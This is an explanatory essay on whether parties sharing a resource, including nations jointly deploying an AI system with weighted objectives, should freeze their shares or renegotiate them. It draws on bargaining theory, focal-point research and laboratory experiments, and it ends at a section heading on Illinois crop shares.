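# Fixed shares as focal points and commitments against constant renegotiation

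## What it means to freeze a division among several parties

Parties that own or use something together have to settle how much each one gets. Provinces do this with a national budget, coastal states with a fish stock that crosses their waters, and member countries with the votes in a council. They can agree on the shares once and keep them, or renegotiate whenever a party's position changes. A *frozen share* is one that stays the same whatever later happens to the parties' power, numbers or needs. People defend frozen shares mostly on practical grounds, because everybody knows the numbers and nobody has to argue over them every year. But frozen shares become outdated as the parties' circumstances change.

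The same choice arises for an AI system that serves several *principals*, meaning the persons, groups or states on whose behalf it acts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, starts from two nations, allies or adversaries, that are deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. Because their wishes will sometimes conflict, they have to agree how far the machine should favour each of them. A couple who buy a household robot have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the nations can't agree, each may get its own machine, which could lead to an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe. Giving the machine only the values that all its principals hold doesn't easily solve the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks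 fast as more people count, and that what remains, such as "justice" or "welfare", is too coarse to direct a system.

Critch's nations choose the machine's policy before it starts work. Suppose that ten years later one of them has become far stronger than the other. The machine still weighs their interests as it did on the first day, although the stronger nation could now win better terms.

### A worked example

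Two states, A and B, jointly run an AI system that yields 100 units of value a year. If the arrangement collapsed, each would fall back on a smaller system of its own worth 30, which is its *disagreement payoff*. The two states make 60 apart and 100 together, so cooperation adds 40, which economists call the surplus. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 30 plus 20, and the division is 50:50. Each state's *share*, the fraction of the divided good that it receives, is then one half.

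*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the equal split from a few conditions on a bargain between two rational people of equal skill. They don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they come out equal. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the result. Only the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no cooperation meets these conditions. If each would get 30 without cooperating, the product is 20 × 20 = 400 at 50:50 and 30 × 10 = 300 at 60:40. When the parties can pass value to each other in a medium like money, and each values it in proportion to the amount, Nash's rule reduces to equal profit for each.

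Now let power shift. A develops better chips and B loses its main supplier, so that A alone would make 50 and B alone would make 10. The surplus is still 40 and each party's half of it is still 20, but A adds its 20 to 50 and B adds its 20 to 10. A new bargain gives 70:30. In general, if $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the disagreement payoffs, A's bargained share is

$$50 + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}$$

*Renegotiation* means reopening a division that the parties have already agreed on, and here it would move 20 units a year from B to A. The *mismatch* is the gap between a party's frozen share and the share its present power would win, which for A is 20 units a year. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a similar situation between humans and an increasingly powerful AI. The two sides can make a second agreement based on the new levels of capability and bargaining power,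 which creates a commitment problem.

If the division stays at 50:50, A receives 50, which it could also make alone, so it is indifferent between staying and leaving. B receives 50 instead of 10, so the whole surplus now goes to B.

A frozen share still beats no deal for everyone only within a certain range of power. A 50:50 division does so as long as neither party could make more than 50 alone, which means the mismatch can be at most half the surplus.

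| A alone, B alone | Surplus | New bargain | Mismatch | A's gain from staying at 50:50 | B's gain from staying at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 40 | 50:50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50, 10 | 40 | 70:30 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 60, 0 | 40 | 80:20 | 30 | −10 | 50 |
| 55, 35 | 10 | 60:40 | 10 | −5 | 15 |

With payoffs of 55 and 35, a mismatch of only 10 is enough to make A leave, because the parties have become nearly self-sufficient and lose little by breaking up. The size of the power shift is therefore not enough to predict whether a frozen share will hold. With payoffs of 60 and 0, A leaves and B drops from 50 to nothing, when B could have kept 20 by conceding a new bargain. B has good reason to refuse to reopen the division until A would gain by leaving, at which point B should propose a new one.

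### How firm the range is

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) reaches the same range by modelling two states that bargain over territory and can resort to force. Suppose a state values territory in proportion to its size, holds a fraction $q$ of it, would win a war with probability $p$ and would bear a cost $c$ for fighting. War is worth $p - c$ to that state, so it gains by force only if $p - q$ exceeds $c$. Neither side attacks when the existing division is close to the distribution of power. The numbers above fit this model exactly. If a fight costs each side 20 and A's chance of winning is 70%, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 10. Unlike states that have frozen their shares, however, Powell's states can avoid war by revising the division, and war breaks out only because each is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

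The edge of the range is also less sharp in practice than in the table, because nobody knows in advance what a breakup will cost. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) treats the cost of war as random. In its basic model, the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the value of the whole prize, and both sides see it before they decide. Inherited institutions fix each side's peacetime share, much as a freeze would, and the mismatch is a side's military power minus that share. Only the under-represented side ever attacks, and in the one-period version the chance of war equals the mismatch. With 70% of the military power and half of the resources, A would attack one time in five. The chance equals the mismatch because the costs are evenly spread, but any real uncertainty about costs will replace the sharp edge of the safe range with a risk that rises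 with the mismatch.

The 70:30 result assumes that a party's fallback affects the bargain even when it is worse than the deal on offer, and freezing looks better where that assumption fails. According to Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), the assumption holds if talks may collapse for reasons outside anyone's control, or if the fallback is what a party earns during the dispute, but not if the fallback is an outside offer that a party can take only by leaving for good. A seller who can expect £60,000 for a house from one buyer gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000, because the threat to accept it is not credible. Under this "outside option principle", A's fallback of 50 would not change the bargain, because A already gets 50. A fallback of 60 would shift the split only to 60:40.

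The mismatch in the example is therefore 20 or zero, depending on what happens during a dispute. If the shared AI keeps running and paying out while the principals argue, the fallback is an exit, and A could not have won more than the frozen 50:50 by bargaining. If either side can halt the AI, what each would earn during the dispute matters, and 70:30 is the better guide.

### Four things that can be frozen

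The 50:50 in the example is a percentage, so the states share any shortfall. If the system's yield drops from 100 to 80, each state gets 40 instead of 50. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers an agreement of this type, in which the United States and China settle on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

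An absolute amount, unlike a fraction, can become unworkable when the total changes, even if no party has become stronger. If A has a right to 50 units rather than to half, a fall in the total from 100 to 80 leaves B with 30. If both have a right to 50, they are together owed 20 units that don't exist. The Colorado River is an example. According to The Denver Gazette, the 1922 compact and the law built around it entitle the upper and lower basins to 75 million acre-feet each over ten years, or 15 million a year between them. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre one foot deep.) The river could then supply almost 18 million a year. Flows have since declined, but the Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026) still uses 7.5 million acre-feet as the "normal" yearly supply for Arizona, California and Nevada. In August 2026 the two main reservoirs held 12.5 million acre-feet in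 total, the least since before 1963. The seven states in the basin could not agree on new operating terms, even after the federal government convened their governors several times. For 2027 the Interior Department is cutting deliveries to the three lower states by 1.25 million acre-feet.

Parties can also freeze a voting weight. A *weight* is the number that sets how much one party's vote or interests count in a joint decision, and it can be a poor measure of what the party gets. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, with votes in proportion to equity. The United States would hold 52%, a figure chosen for feasibility, to reflect its present dominance in AI. Most decisions need a simple majority, so 52% gives the United States full control over them. Decisions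 about what the AI should aim at need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so there 52% gives it a veto. Freezing a voting weight therefore fixes very little if the majority rule can still change. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, so it freezes neither permanently. Definitive terms must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

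Critch's nations would bargain over something closer to a weight in the objective that the AI maximises. In the simplest version, from which both Critch and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) depart, the machine scores each principal's satisfaction, multiplies each score by that principal's weight, and picks the policy with the highest total. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys current research on combined objectives of this general kind, including methods that merge the preferences of different groups through welfare or bargaining formulas. Equal weights do not guarantee equal amounts of anything, because the machine spends effort wherever it raises the total most, and that may favour the principal whose wishes take little effort to satisfy.

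### The argument for freezing

The case for frozen shares rests on four premises:

1. Renegotiation is costly.
2. Some divisions attract agreement, because each party expects the others to expect them (Thomas Schelling's idea of a *focal point*).
3. The parties can make a division binding, so that it holds when one of them would rather reopen it.
4. The harm from mismatch is smaller than the cost of the renegotiation that freezing avoids.

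Each time the parties reopen the division, they spend time negotiating and put the whole surplus at risk, because, as Critch argues, parties are more likely to give up and build separate machines when bargaining over a shared one is difficult or complicated. An obvious division such as 50:50 helps the parties agree at the start with little haggling, but its obviousness gives A little reason to keep to it later, when A could have 70.

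This is why the division must be binding. Inside the range, A gains nothing by leaving but gains 20 a year if it can get the division reopened, so B must be able to refuse to reopen it, and A must believe that B will refuse. Outside the range, refusal isn't enough, and something must stop A from leaving. Forethought sees the same difficulty between great powers, where a side that is confident it could take most of the resources by defecting has a strong reason to defect, and no higher authority can stop it.

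The comparison between mismatch and bargaining costs is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because the 20 units that A forgoes each year are easily mistaken for a loss, when in fact B has them. Together, the two parties lose only what a breakdown destroys. The one-period model of Herrera and colleagues allows a rough calculation of this loss, which equals the square of the mismatch when both are measured as fractions of the whole. At a mismatch of 20 points the expected loss is 4 units out of 100, and at 40 points it is 16. If reopening the division costs 5 units in talks and delay, freezing is better than reopening at 20 points but worse at 40. The loss falls entirely on the party that the freeze favours. At a mismatch of 20, A expects 52 and B expects 44, which is still well above the 30 that B would get from a new bargain.

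These figures are only as reliable as the assumption about costs, and they probably make freezing look better than it is. In the two-period version of the model, forward-looking parties may be more willing to fight, because a victory also improves their later position. The figures also omit any loss of *legitimacy*, the acceptance of an arrangement as rightful, which may disappear long before any party walks out.

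For an AI's objective, "set once" means that the principals choose the weights before the system starts work and keep no procedure for changing them. At the start, when they know least about which parties will be strong, they have to judge the likely mismatch between the weights and the parties' strength over the system's whole working life.

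## What repeated renegotiation costs

States A and B can finish renegotiating because each has a veto. Once they agree on a division that uses up the whole yield, neither can get more without the other's consent. Three parties that decide by majority may never reach a stable division.

### Majority votes that go in circles

Suppose three voters divide 100 units and any two of them can outvote the third. They start at 50:50:0. The third voter proposes 60:0:40, which is better for the first voter and the third. The second voter, left with nothing, proposes 0:40:60, and the third agrees. The first voter then proposes 50:50:0, and the second accepts, which returns the group to its original division. Any other division can also be overturned, because someone must hold a positive amount, and the other two voters both gain by splitting it between them.

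This game has an empty *core*, which means that whatever the outcome, some group of players could act together to make all its members better off. Humphreys (2008) points out in *Coalitions* that Nash's rule would give each voter a third, but suits only cases in which the players must all agree or get nothing. Here two voters can do better by leaving out the third.

Real committees don't go round forever, because rules settle who may propose and when the voting stops. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, built such rules into a model. Chance picks one voter to propose a division, and bargaining ends if a majority accepts it. Otherwise chance picks a proposer again, and the delay costs something, say a fifth of the total. A voter who turns down an offer can then expect, on average, a third of the remaining 80 units, which is 26.7. The proposer therefore offers 26.7 to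 one other voter, gives the last voter nothing and keeps 73.3. With $n$ voters, a proposer who needs $m$ other votes, and a fraction $\delta$ of the total left after a rejection, the proposer's share is

$$1 - \frac{m\delta}{n}$$

This solution assumes that voters ignore how anyone behaved in the past. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (1999) found that the proposer does have an advantage in the laboratory. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) found that this advantage is much weaker than the model predicts, because partners refuse the small shares it assigns them.

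Baron and Ferejohn's voters divide one sum once. In *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis 2004), three voters divide a new sum every period, with last period's division as the default if a proposal fails. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis derives, this default gives no lasting protection to voters who did well last time. The proposer eventually takes everything in every period, whatever the initial division and however much the voters care about the future.

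*On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) explains how one voter comes to take everything. Suppose the default is 50:50:0. If chance picks the first voter to propose, that voter proposes 100:0:0, and the third votes yes because they lose nothing now and gain a better position later. Once 100:0:0 is the default, two voters have nothing, so if either proposes next, they can take the whole sum with the other's vote. If chance instead picks the third voter at 50:50:0, that voter must give 50 to one of the others and can keep only 50. Such two-way splits soon disappear, and the expected wait until one voter takes everything is at most two and a half periods.

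From then on, one randomly chosen voter gets the whole sum each period. Over many periods each voter still averages a third, and no money is lost, so the instability harms only voters who dislike swings. If a voter's satisfaction rises with the square root of what they get, a one-in-three chance of 100 units is worth about as much to them as a guaranteed 11, and a frozen third would be worth three times as much. But this overstates the benefit of freezing, because voters who dislike swings also bargain differently. Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, calculated that the equilibrium divisions become more equal as that dislike grows.

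### How parties waste what they are dividing

In Kalandrakis's game, the voters' actions don't affect how much money there is to divide. Real parties can raise or lower the total, and the prospect of bargaining again affects whether they do.

Repeated renegotiation can discourage investment. Suppose A could close part of its own smaller AI system and move the engineers to the joint one. The joint yield would rise from 100 to 110, while A's fallback would drop from 30 to 20. If the states then renegotiate, the surplus is 110 − 20 − 30 = 60. A gets 20 + 30 = 50, exactly what it had before, and B gets 60. A therefore has no reason to spend anything on the move. Economists call this *hold-up*. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) explain in *Contracts as Reference Points* that parties will invest too little if they expect to share the fruits of an investment in a later renegotiation.

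If the division were fixed at 50:50, A would get 55, so it would make the move at any cost below 5. But A would receive only half of the 10 units it adds, so it would still refuse a move that costs 7, even though the two states together would gain 3. A would get the full return only if B received a fixed amount and A kept the rest, but that risks the Colorado River's problem.

Renegotiation also gives people a reason to lobby. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this inside firms and called the waste *influence costs*. Employees trying to sway a decision spend working hours making their case and slant the information they pass on, which makes the decision worse. One remedy is to give managers less discretion over choices that mostly move benefits from one person to another.

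To illustrate the scale, suppose two states lobby over 20 units, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total lobbying. Each does best by spending 5 when the other does the same, because beyond that, extra lobbying uses up more than it wins. Their efforts cancel out and each state wins 10, but together they have spent 10 on lobbying.

Delay can be even more expensive. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen explained in 1991 why governments put off financial reforms that everyone expects eventually. Two groups each want the other to bear more of the cost, and neither knows how much the wait is hurting the other, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*.

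Suppose states A and B must choose between a 60:40 and a 40:60 split, and each loses 2 units for every month without a deal. The state that outlasts the other gets 20 units more than if it had given in, so waiting another month is worthwhile if the other side is at least 10% likely to give in during that month. If both give in at that rate, the standoff lasts about five months and the two states together lose about 20 units, as much as they were fighting over.

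In both examples the cost of reopening grows with the amount in dispute, so freezing compares better than it did when reopening had a flat cost of 5 units. In the model of Herrera and colleagues, the expected loss from a freeze is 16 units at a mismatch of 40 points, while a lobbying contest over 40 units would cost 20. On these assumptions, freezing costs less up to a mismatch of 50 points.

Parties can also build up their strength for the next round. If A spends 3 units a year to raise its fallback from 30 to 40, a new bargain gives it 55 instead of 50. If B does the same, the division returns to 50:50 and each state is 3 units poorer. The surplus has also shrunk from 40 to 20, so the partnership is easier to break. Where Muthoo's outside option principle applies, this spending gains nothing. A state that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war while it is still strong.

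The same concern can make a party refuse to help its partner. In *Power and Inefficient Institutions* (2025), Busch and Muthoo give the example of landlords in poor villages who also employ the villagers and lend them money. Small farms tend to produce more per acre than large ones, so dividing up the land would raise output. But villagers who owned land would bargain harder over wages and loans, so the landlords refuse to divide it.

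A could face this choice after the power shift that gave it a fallback of 50 against B's 10. Suppose A can share a chip design that adds 10 units to the joint yield but raises B's fallback to 30. A new bargain would then give A 65 and B 45, so A would get 5 less than under the earlier 70:30 split. If the shares were fixed at 70:30, A would get 77 and would gladly share the design.

### Why the parties don't bargain the waste away

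A well-known reply is that B can pay A for the chip design. If the design costs A 5 units and brings B 15, a payment of 6 leaves both better off. The *Coase theorem*, named after the economist Ronald Coase, generalises this. If the parties can bargain effectively and enforce what they agree, and if wealth doesn't change how they value the options, they will choose the arrangement with the largest total value. Their bargaining power then affects only how they share that value.

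Busch and Muthoo identify two conditions that fail in cases like the landlord's. The parties can't make binding commitments, so the villagers can't promise to go on accepting the old wages once they own land. The villagers also don't have and can't borrow enough money to compensate the landlord in advance. B would be in the same position, because paying A in advance for 20 years of losing 5 units a year would take 100 units, more than three times what B receives in a year at 70:30.

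Economists more often attribute failed negotiations to private information, which drives the war of attrition, but in Busch and Muthoo's model the parties know everything about each other and still fail to agree. A small inequality in bargaining power favours efficient change in the model, while a large one tends to block it. If that is right, renegotiation works worst after a large shift in power, when a fixed share is also most out of date.

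Freezing a share, like renegotiating it efficiently, requires some ability to make commitments. But if A and B could commit to anything, they could agree on a price for the chip design and on who pays for the engineers' move, and they would have little need for a frozen share. The case for freezing is therefore strongest when the parties can hold each other to one simple number but not to the many detailed promises that efficient renegotiation would require.

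### Fixed and flexible prices in an experiment

Even parties that reach a deal may resent its terms and do their part badly. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore suggested that people treat a contract as a *reference point*. They don't feel entitled to anything outside it, but if it leaves room for several outcomes, each side hopes for the one that suits it best, and somebody is disappointed.

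To test this idea, Fehr and colleagues had students in Zurich play buyers and sellers for 15 rounds, in groups of four that changed every round. Each buyer first chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one with a range of prices. Sellers then competed in an auction, which set the rigid price or the bottom of the flexible range. The seller's cost was then drawn at random and was either 20 (with a probability of 80%) or 80. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picked the price once the cost was known. Under a rigid contract, the price stayed fixed, and the buyer and seller did not trade if the cost was high.

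Finally, the seller chose between normal and low quality. Low quality cut the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, flexible contracts would always be better for the buyer, because they allow trade at either cost.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
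| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| Both together | 96.0 | 96.1 |

Sellers with flexible contracts delivered low quality far more often, even though buyers paid them more. Every seller worked under both kinds of contract, so differences between sellers don't explain the gap. When the experimenters narrowed the price range by lowering its top from 140 to 95, only one price was possible when costs were high, and the share of those high-cost trades with normal quality rose from 70% to 95%.

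Rigid terms reduced quarrels over performance but did not raise the two sides' combined earnings, since buyers gained about 9 points and sellers lost about 9. When the cost was low, a rigid contract produced 8.5 points more in total than a flexible one. When the cost was high, it produced 26.6 points less because the trade fell through. If behavior stayed the same, rigid contracts would raise the total only if high costs occurred less than about a quarter of the time. The value of frozen shares also depends a good deal on how often circumstances change enough to make the old terms unworkable.

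The benefit also depended on the auction. When a random device set prices at the same levels as before, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and buyers no longer earned significantly more from them. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* likewise found that contracts stop working as reference points when competition doesn't set the terms. In that version, where buyers knew the price before they chose a contract, normal quality fell to 67%. Two nations choosing the weights in a shared AI's objective have no competing bidders to make the terms look fair, so the weaker results are probably the better guide to their behavior.

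Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's follow-up experiment, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, let buyers replace a contract whenever they liked. Sellers still accepted a fixed price if the buyer left it alone. When buyers raised the price so that a high-cost trade could go ahead, some sellers delivered low quality, but the trade was still well worth making. When buyers cut the price to take more for themselves, low quality became much more common. Buyers earned significantly more from rigid contracts that they could revise than from flexible ones. These results favour a share that the parties normally leave alone but can reopen when both would gain over one that nobody can ever change.

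### Groups that settle down on their own

Groups that bargain repeatedly in the laboratory mostly keep the same partners and shares, although the voting models suggest they would keep changing them. Battaglini and Palfrey tested the game that Kalandrakis had analysed, with 60 units to divide each round. If voters value every unit equally, the theory predicts that a near-even split will survive a round only 3% of the time and that one player will soon be taking almost everything. In the experiment, even splits were common, players rarely took almost everything, and divisions tended to last. Battaglini and Palfrey think this happened because players valued additional units less the more they already had. They don't attribute it to fairness, because people voted selfishly and looked little beyond the current round.

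In *Persistence of Power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman 2016), groups of three students, 156 students in all, repeatedly divided 200 tokens. If a proposal failed, the budget shrank by a fifth and a new proposer was chosen at random. The previous round's division was not the default, so the game was closer to Baron and Ferejohn's model played repeatedly. Students could message each other before each proposal.

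At least about 95% of first proposals passed, so there was little costly delay. When a new proposer was picked at random each round, 72% of these approved proposals gave something to all three players. In another version, the group could vote to keep a successful proposer. The standard theory predicts that it never will, because the other players would rather have a chance at the role, but proposers kept their position more than 94% of the time. Proposers who shared with only one player chose the same partner again 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Players remembered who had cooperated and punished those who hadn't, although the standard theory assumes they don't.

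These results count against the claim that renegotiation is always costly, though the stability was not equally good for everyone. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020), the published version, classifies the outcomes in groups that could keep their proposer. In 57% of them, two players shared everything and the third got nothing, and players who got nothing tended to keep getting nothing. Those groups had in effect frozen one member's share at zero without any formal rule.

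The experiments also didn't include the change that makes renegotiation difficult, which is one party becoming stronger than the others, as A did when it developed better chips. The budget was the same every round, and the players differed only in who had the right to propose. Records of disputes among parties whose strength or needs changed have to come from outside the laboratory, for instance from Belgian railway budgets and Atlantic mackerel quotas.

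### When the old agreement blocks the new one

Parties that can renegotiate may still fail to make changes that all of them want. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model two players who choose between two policies in every period. Their preferences shift with circumstances, and the last policy stays in force unless both vote to replace it. In a recession, for example, fiscal conservatives may agree that the government should spend more but still vote against an increase, because their opponents could block a return to lower spending after the recession.

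Suppose a policy change would bring each side 2 units this year, but there is an even chance that next year one side will lose 6 units under the new policy while the other benefits and vetoes a return to the old one. The side at risk expects to lose 3 units later in exchange for 2 now, so it votes no. Dziuda and Loeper show that even players with very similar preferences can behave as if they were bitterly opposed. If they care enough about the future, they may never change the policy. They then get the same result as under a freeze, but also spend time and effort on talks.

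Dziuda and Loeper extend the model to larger groups and find that the problem gets worse as the required majority rises. More players have to agree, and each becomes more reluctant to give up a favourable default. This is a drawback of the two-thirds rule in Forethought's proposal.

Their preferred remedy is an automatic *sunset clause*, under which each new policy expires after one period and the players return to a fixed default. The side at risk in the example could then accept the 2 units this year without giving its opponent a veto over next year's policy. Under fairly mild conditions, the players are better off overall with this rule than with a default that follows the last agreement. The rule fixes only what happens when the players fail to agree, so they can still choose a different policy every year.

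## Focal points: why some divisions hold without enforcement

A fixed default helps only if the parties can agree on one, and states A and B have no court above them to choose it. At the start of the example, any division that gives each state more than 30 is better for both than no deal. Suppose each state names its claim once, and the deal fails if the claims add up to more than 100. If A is sure that B will claim 55, A does best to claim 45, and if B is sure that A will claim 45, B does best to claim 55. The same is true of 50:50, 62:38 and every other division in the range. All of these divisions are *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep to them without an outside body compelling it. But A and B lack a reason to expect one of these divisions rather than another.

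### Expectations that confirm each other

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, looked for that reason in details that economists usually leave out. He gave about 40 people puzzles in which they had to match other people's answers without communicating. When they had to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. When they had to meet a stranger in New York with no agreed place or time, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Since no answer was right in itself, people looked for one that the other person would also find obvious and would expect them to find obvious.

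Players often coordinated even when they wanted different answers. In one puzzle, two players won money only if they chose the same side of a coin. Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 second players, 15 still chose heads, which paid them less. In another puzzle, two players each claimed part of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50.

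Negotiators who can talk don't need to guess in this way, but they still need to know when to stop conceding. Inside the range, each side would rather give up a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Schelling argues that they reach agreement only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and he defends a conspicuous number with the question "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly stop there, while someone who comes down to 49% looks as if they will keep conceding.

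So B has a reason to refuse even a small request. Giving up 2 of its 50 units is a small loss, but at 52:48 B has no obvious next place to stop, and A may soon ask for 2 more. If B expects to end up at 60:40, it will treat the first concession as a loss of 10. Refusing can also break up a partnership that both sides want to keep. Suppose A's fallback rises to 51 and B's drops to 9. Both states would be better off at 52:48 than apart, but B may refuse because A can't convince B that it will stop at 52.

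### Possession as an obvious rule

Often the most obvious division is the one that already exists. David Hume argued this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he considers people who are forming a society and must settle who owns what. Hume thought that giving each thing to the person it suits most would cause endless quarrels, because one thing may suit several people and everyone is biased in their own favour. Who holds what at present is much easier to see. People also mind losing what they have long enjoyed more than going without what they never had. Without any promises, each person leaves the others' holdings alone because they expect the same in return, just as two people can row a boat together without a contract.

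Myerson (2009) expresses a similar idea as a game in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. Two people each choose whether to claim an object or defer. If only one claims it, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each loses 1. When they can't tell whose it is and both follow the same rule, the only stable rule is to claim it nine times out of ten. Each then averages zero because the losses from conflict cancel the gains from getting the object. If both recognise one of them as the owner, the owner claims, the other defers and neither can gain by switching.

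Great powers may sometimes behave like this. The economist Robert Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States and the Soviet Union may have had a tacit understanding to give way in each other's sphere of influence. That could help explain why the Americans did not act when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, and why the Soviets backed down over Cuba in 1962.

Hume held that present possession should settle ownership only once, when the society forms. If people kept applying the rule, they would reward every theft, since the thief is always the present possessor. A frozen share respects this limit because it starts from what the parties hold on the first day and ignores anything they seize later.

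But possession isn't always clear. Hume tells of two Greek colonies whose messengers raced to claim a deserted city. The slower messenger threw a spear into the gate before the other arrived, and the colonies then argued over who had taken possession.

### What a conspicuous division doesn't guarantee

A focal division need not be fair. In one of Schelling's puzzles, someone has lost $16 and the finder wants half of it. The owner and finder can keep the money only if their written claims are compatible. A mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All 15 people who tried the puzzle wrote down the mediator's figures, whichever role they had. Even an equal split can stand out for reasons other than fairness. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) had pairs of players assign circles to squares on a grid, and paid them for making the same assignment.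 Equal division stood out to these players even though it had no bearing on how they shared the money.

The obvious choice can also be wasteful. Schelling imagines two parachutists who land close together but far from the only house on their map. Both walk to the house, a trip they could have avoided if they had been able to talk. A 50:50 split can be just as obvious and still discourage a worthwhile investment, such as moving A's engineers to the joint system.

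A focal division isn't binding and lasts only while each party prefers to match the other's expectations. McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, studied a property dispute in which they held constant both the penalties for disobeying a legal rule and the rule's legitimacy. The rule changed people's behaviour only when they had something to gain by coordinating. By the same logic, announcing a number can help A and B while both want to avoid a breakdown, but it won't stop A from leaving if A does better alone. To prevent that, the states need a way to bind themselves, which Schelling treats as a separate problem.

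### When one side would rather have another number

Schelling's tests were informal, and later experimenters who paid their players confirmed only part of what he found. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) survey this work in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. People find focal points easily when they don't care which answer they match on, but they do much worse when one of them would prefer a different answer.

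Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of players to choose between options labelled X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. When both options gave both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. They then changed the payments so that one player did better if both chose X and the other did better if both chose Y. When a match paid the favoured player $5.10 and the other $5, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from random choice. It was 46% when the favoured player got $6 and 47% when the favoured player got $10.

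Greed explains only some of this. With the larger gaps, most players stopped using the label as a guide and chose the option that paid them more. With a gap of ten cents, players also stopped using the label as a guide, but those whom X favoured were less likely to choose X, perhaps because they expected the others to hold out or were being polite.

But X and Y are very thin cues, and real negotiators may already feel some connection to the things they divide. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) tested richer cues with a "bargaining table", a grid on which each player has a base and discs worth money are scattered. Each player privately claims some discs. If both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. In some layouts each player had one disc nearby, while in others both discs were equally far from both bases. The results table shows the share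 of the available money that players could expect to earn.

| Value of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far from both players |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness greatly helped players coordinate when the discs were worth the same amount. It still helped when they were worth £6 and £5, with more than three quarters of players claiming the disc on their own side, but the benefit almost disappeared at £10 and £1. Focal points can therefore work despite some conflict of interest, but they help least when the difference between the shares is largest.

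A later version of the game, which Isoni, Sugden and Zheng call the "pizza night" game, separates conflict from inequality. One player earns more than the other wherever they meet, so they have no conflict over where to meet. Players coordinated better in this game than when each had a different favourite, even when one earned 17 and the other 4. If this carries over to states, they may find an unequal share easier to accept than a choice between two shares that favour different sides.

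Parties seem to coordinate less well when they are uncertain who will gain than when they have no conflict of interest. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) expected uncertainty to make agreement easier, and hid some of the disc values. Players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves coordinated no better than players who could see the conflict, and possibly worse. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, nearness helped more, but still less than when the discs were equal.

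Another experiment, reported in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), removed the penalty for overclaiming. The data were collected alongside the 2013 experiment, from 100 people who played 24 layouts. If both players claimed the same disc, they lost only that disc, so nobody could do worse by claiming everything. But if both players claimed everything, both got nothing.

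Between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, depending on the layout, and more than half did so in only four layouts. Many of the others claimed a roughly equal share, mostly on their own side. The paper interprets this as a sign that some people consider what would be best for both players rather than for themselves. But so many players claimed everything that most of the money was lost. Pairs could expect to earn 43% of it when they could use nearness as a guide and 40% when they could not, but would have earned 50% by tossing a coin for each disc.

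A and B can also talk. To show what happens when players can, the survey describes a 2014 experiment in which pairs had 90 seconds to change their claims while watching each other's. Their first priority was to divide all the money, and their second was to keep the shares equal. Nearness affected only who got the larger share when equality was impossible. So in open negotiations an equal split is likely to attract agreement, while an arbitrary historical number may do little more than break ties.

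### Crop shares in Illinois

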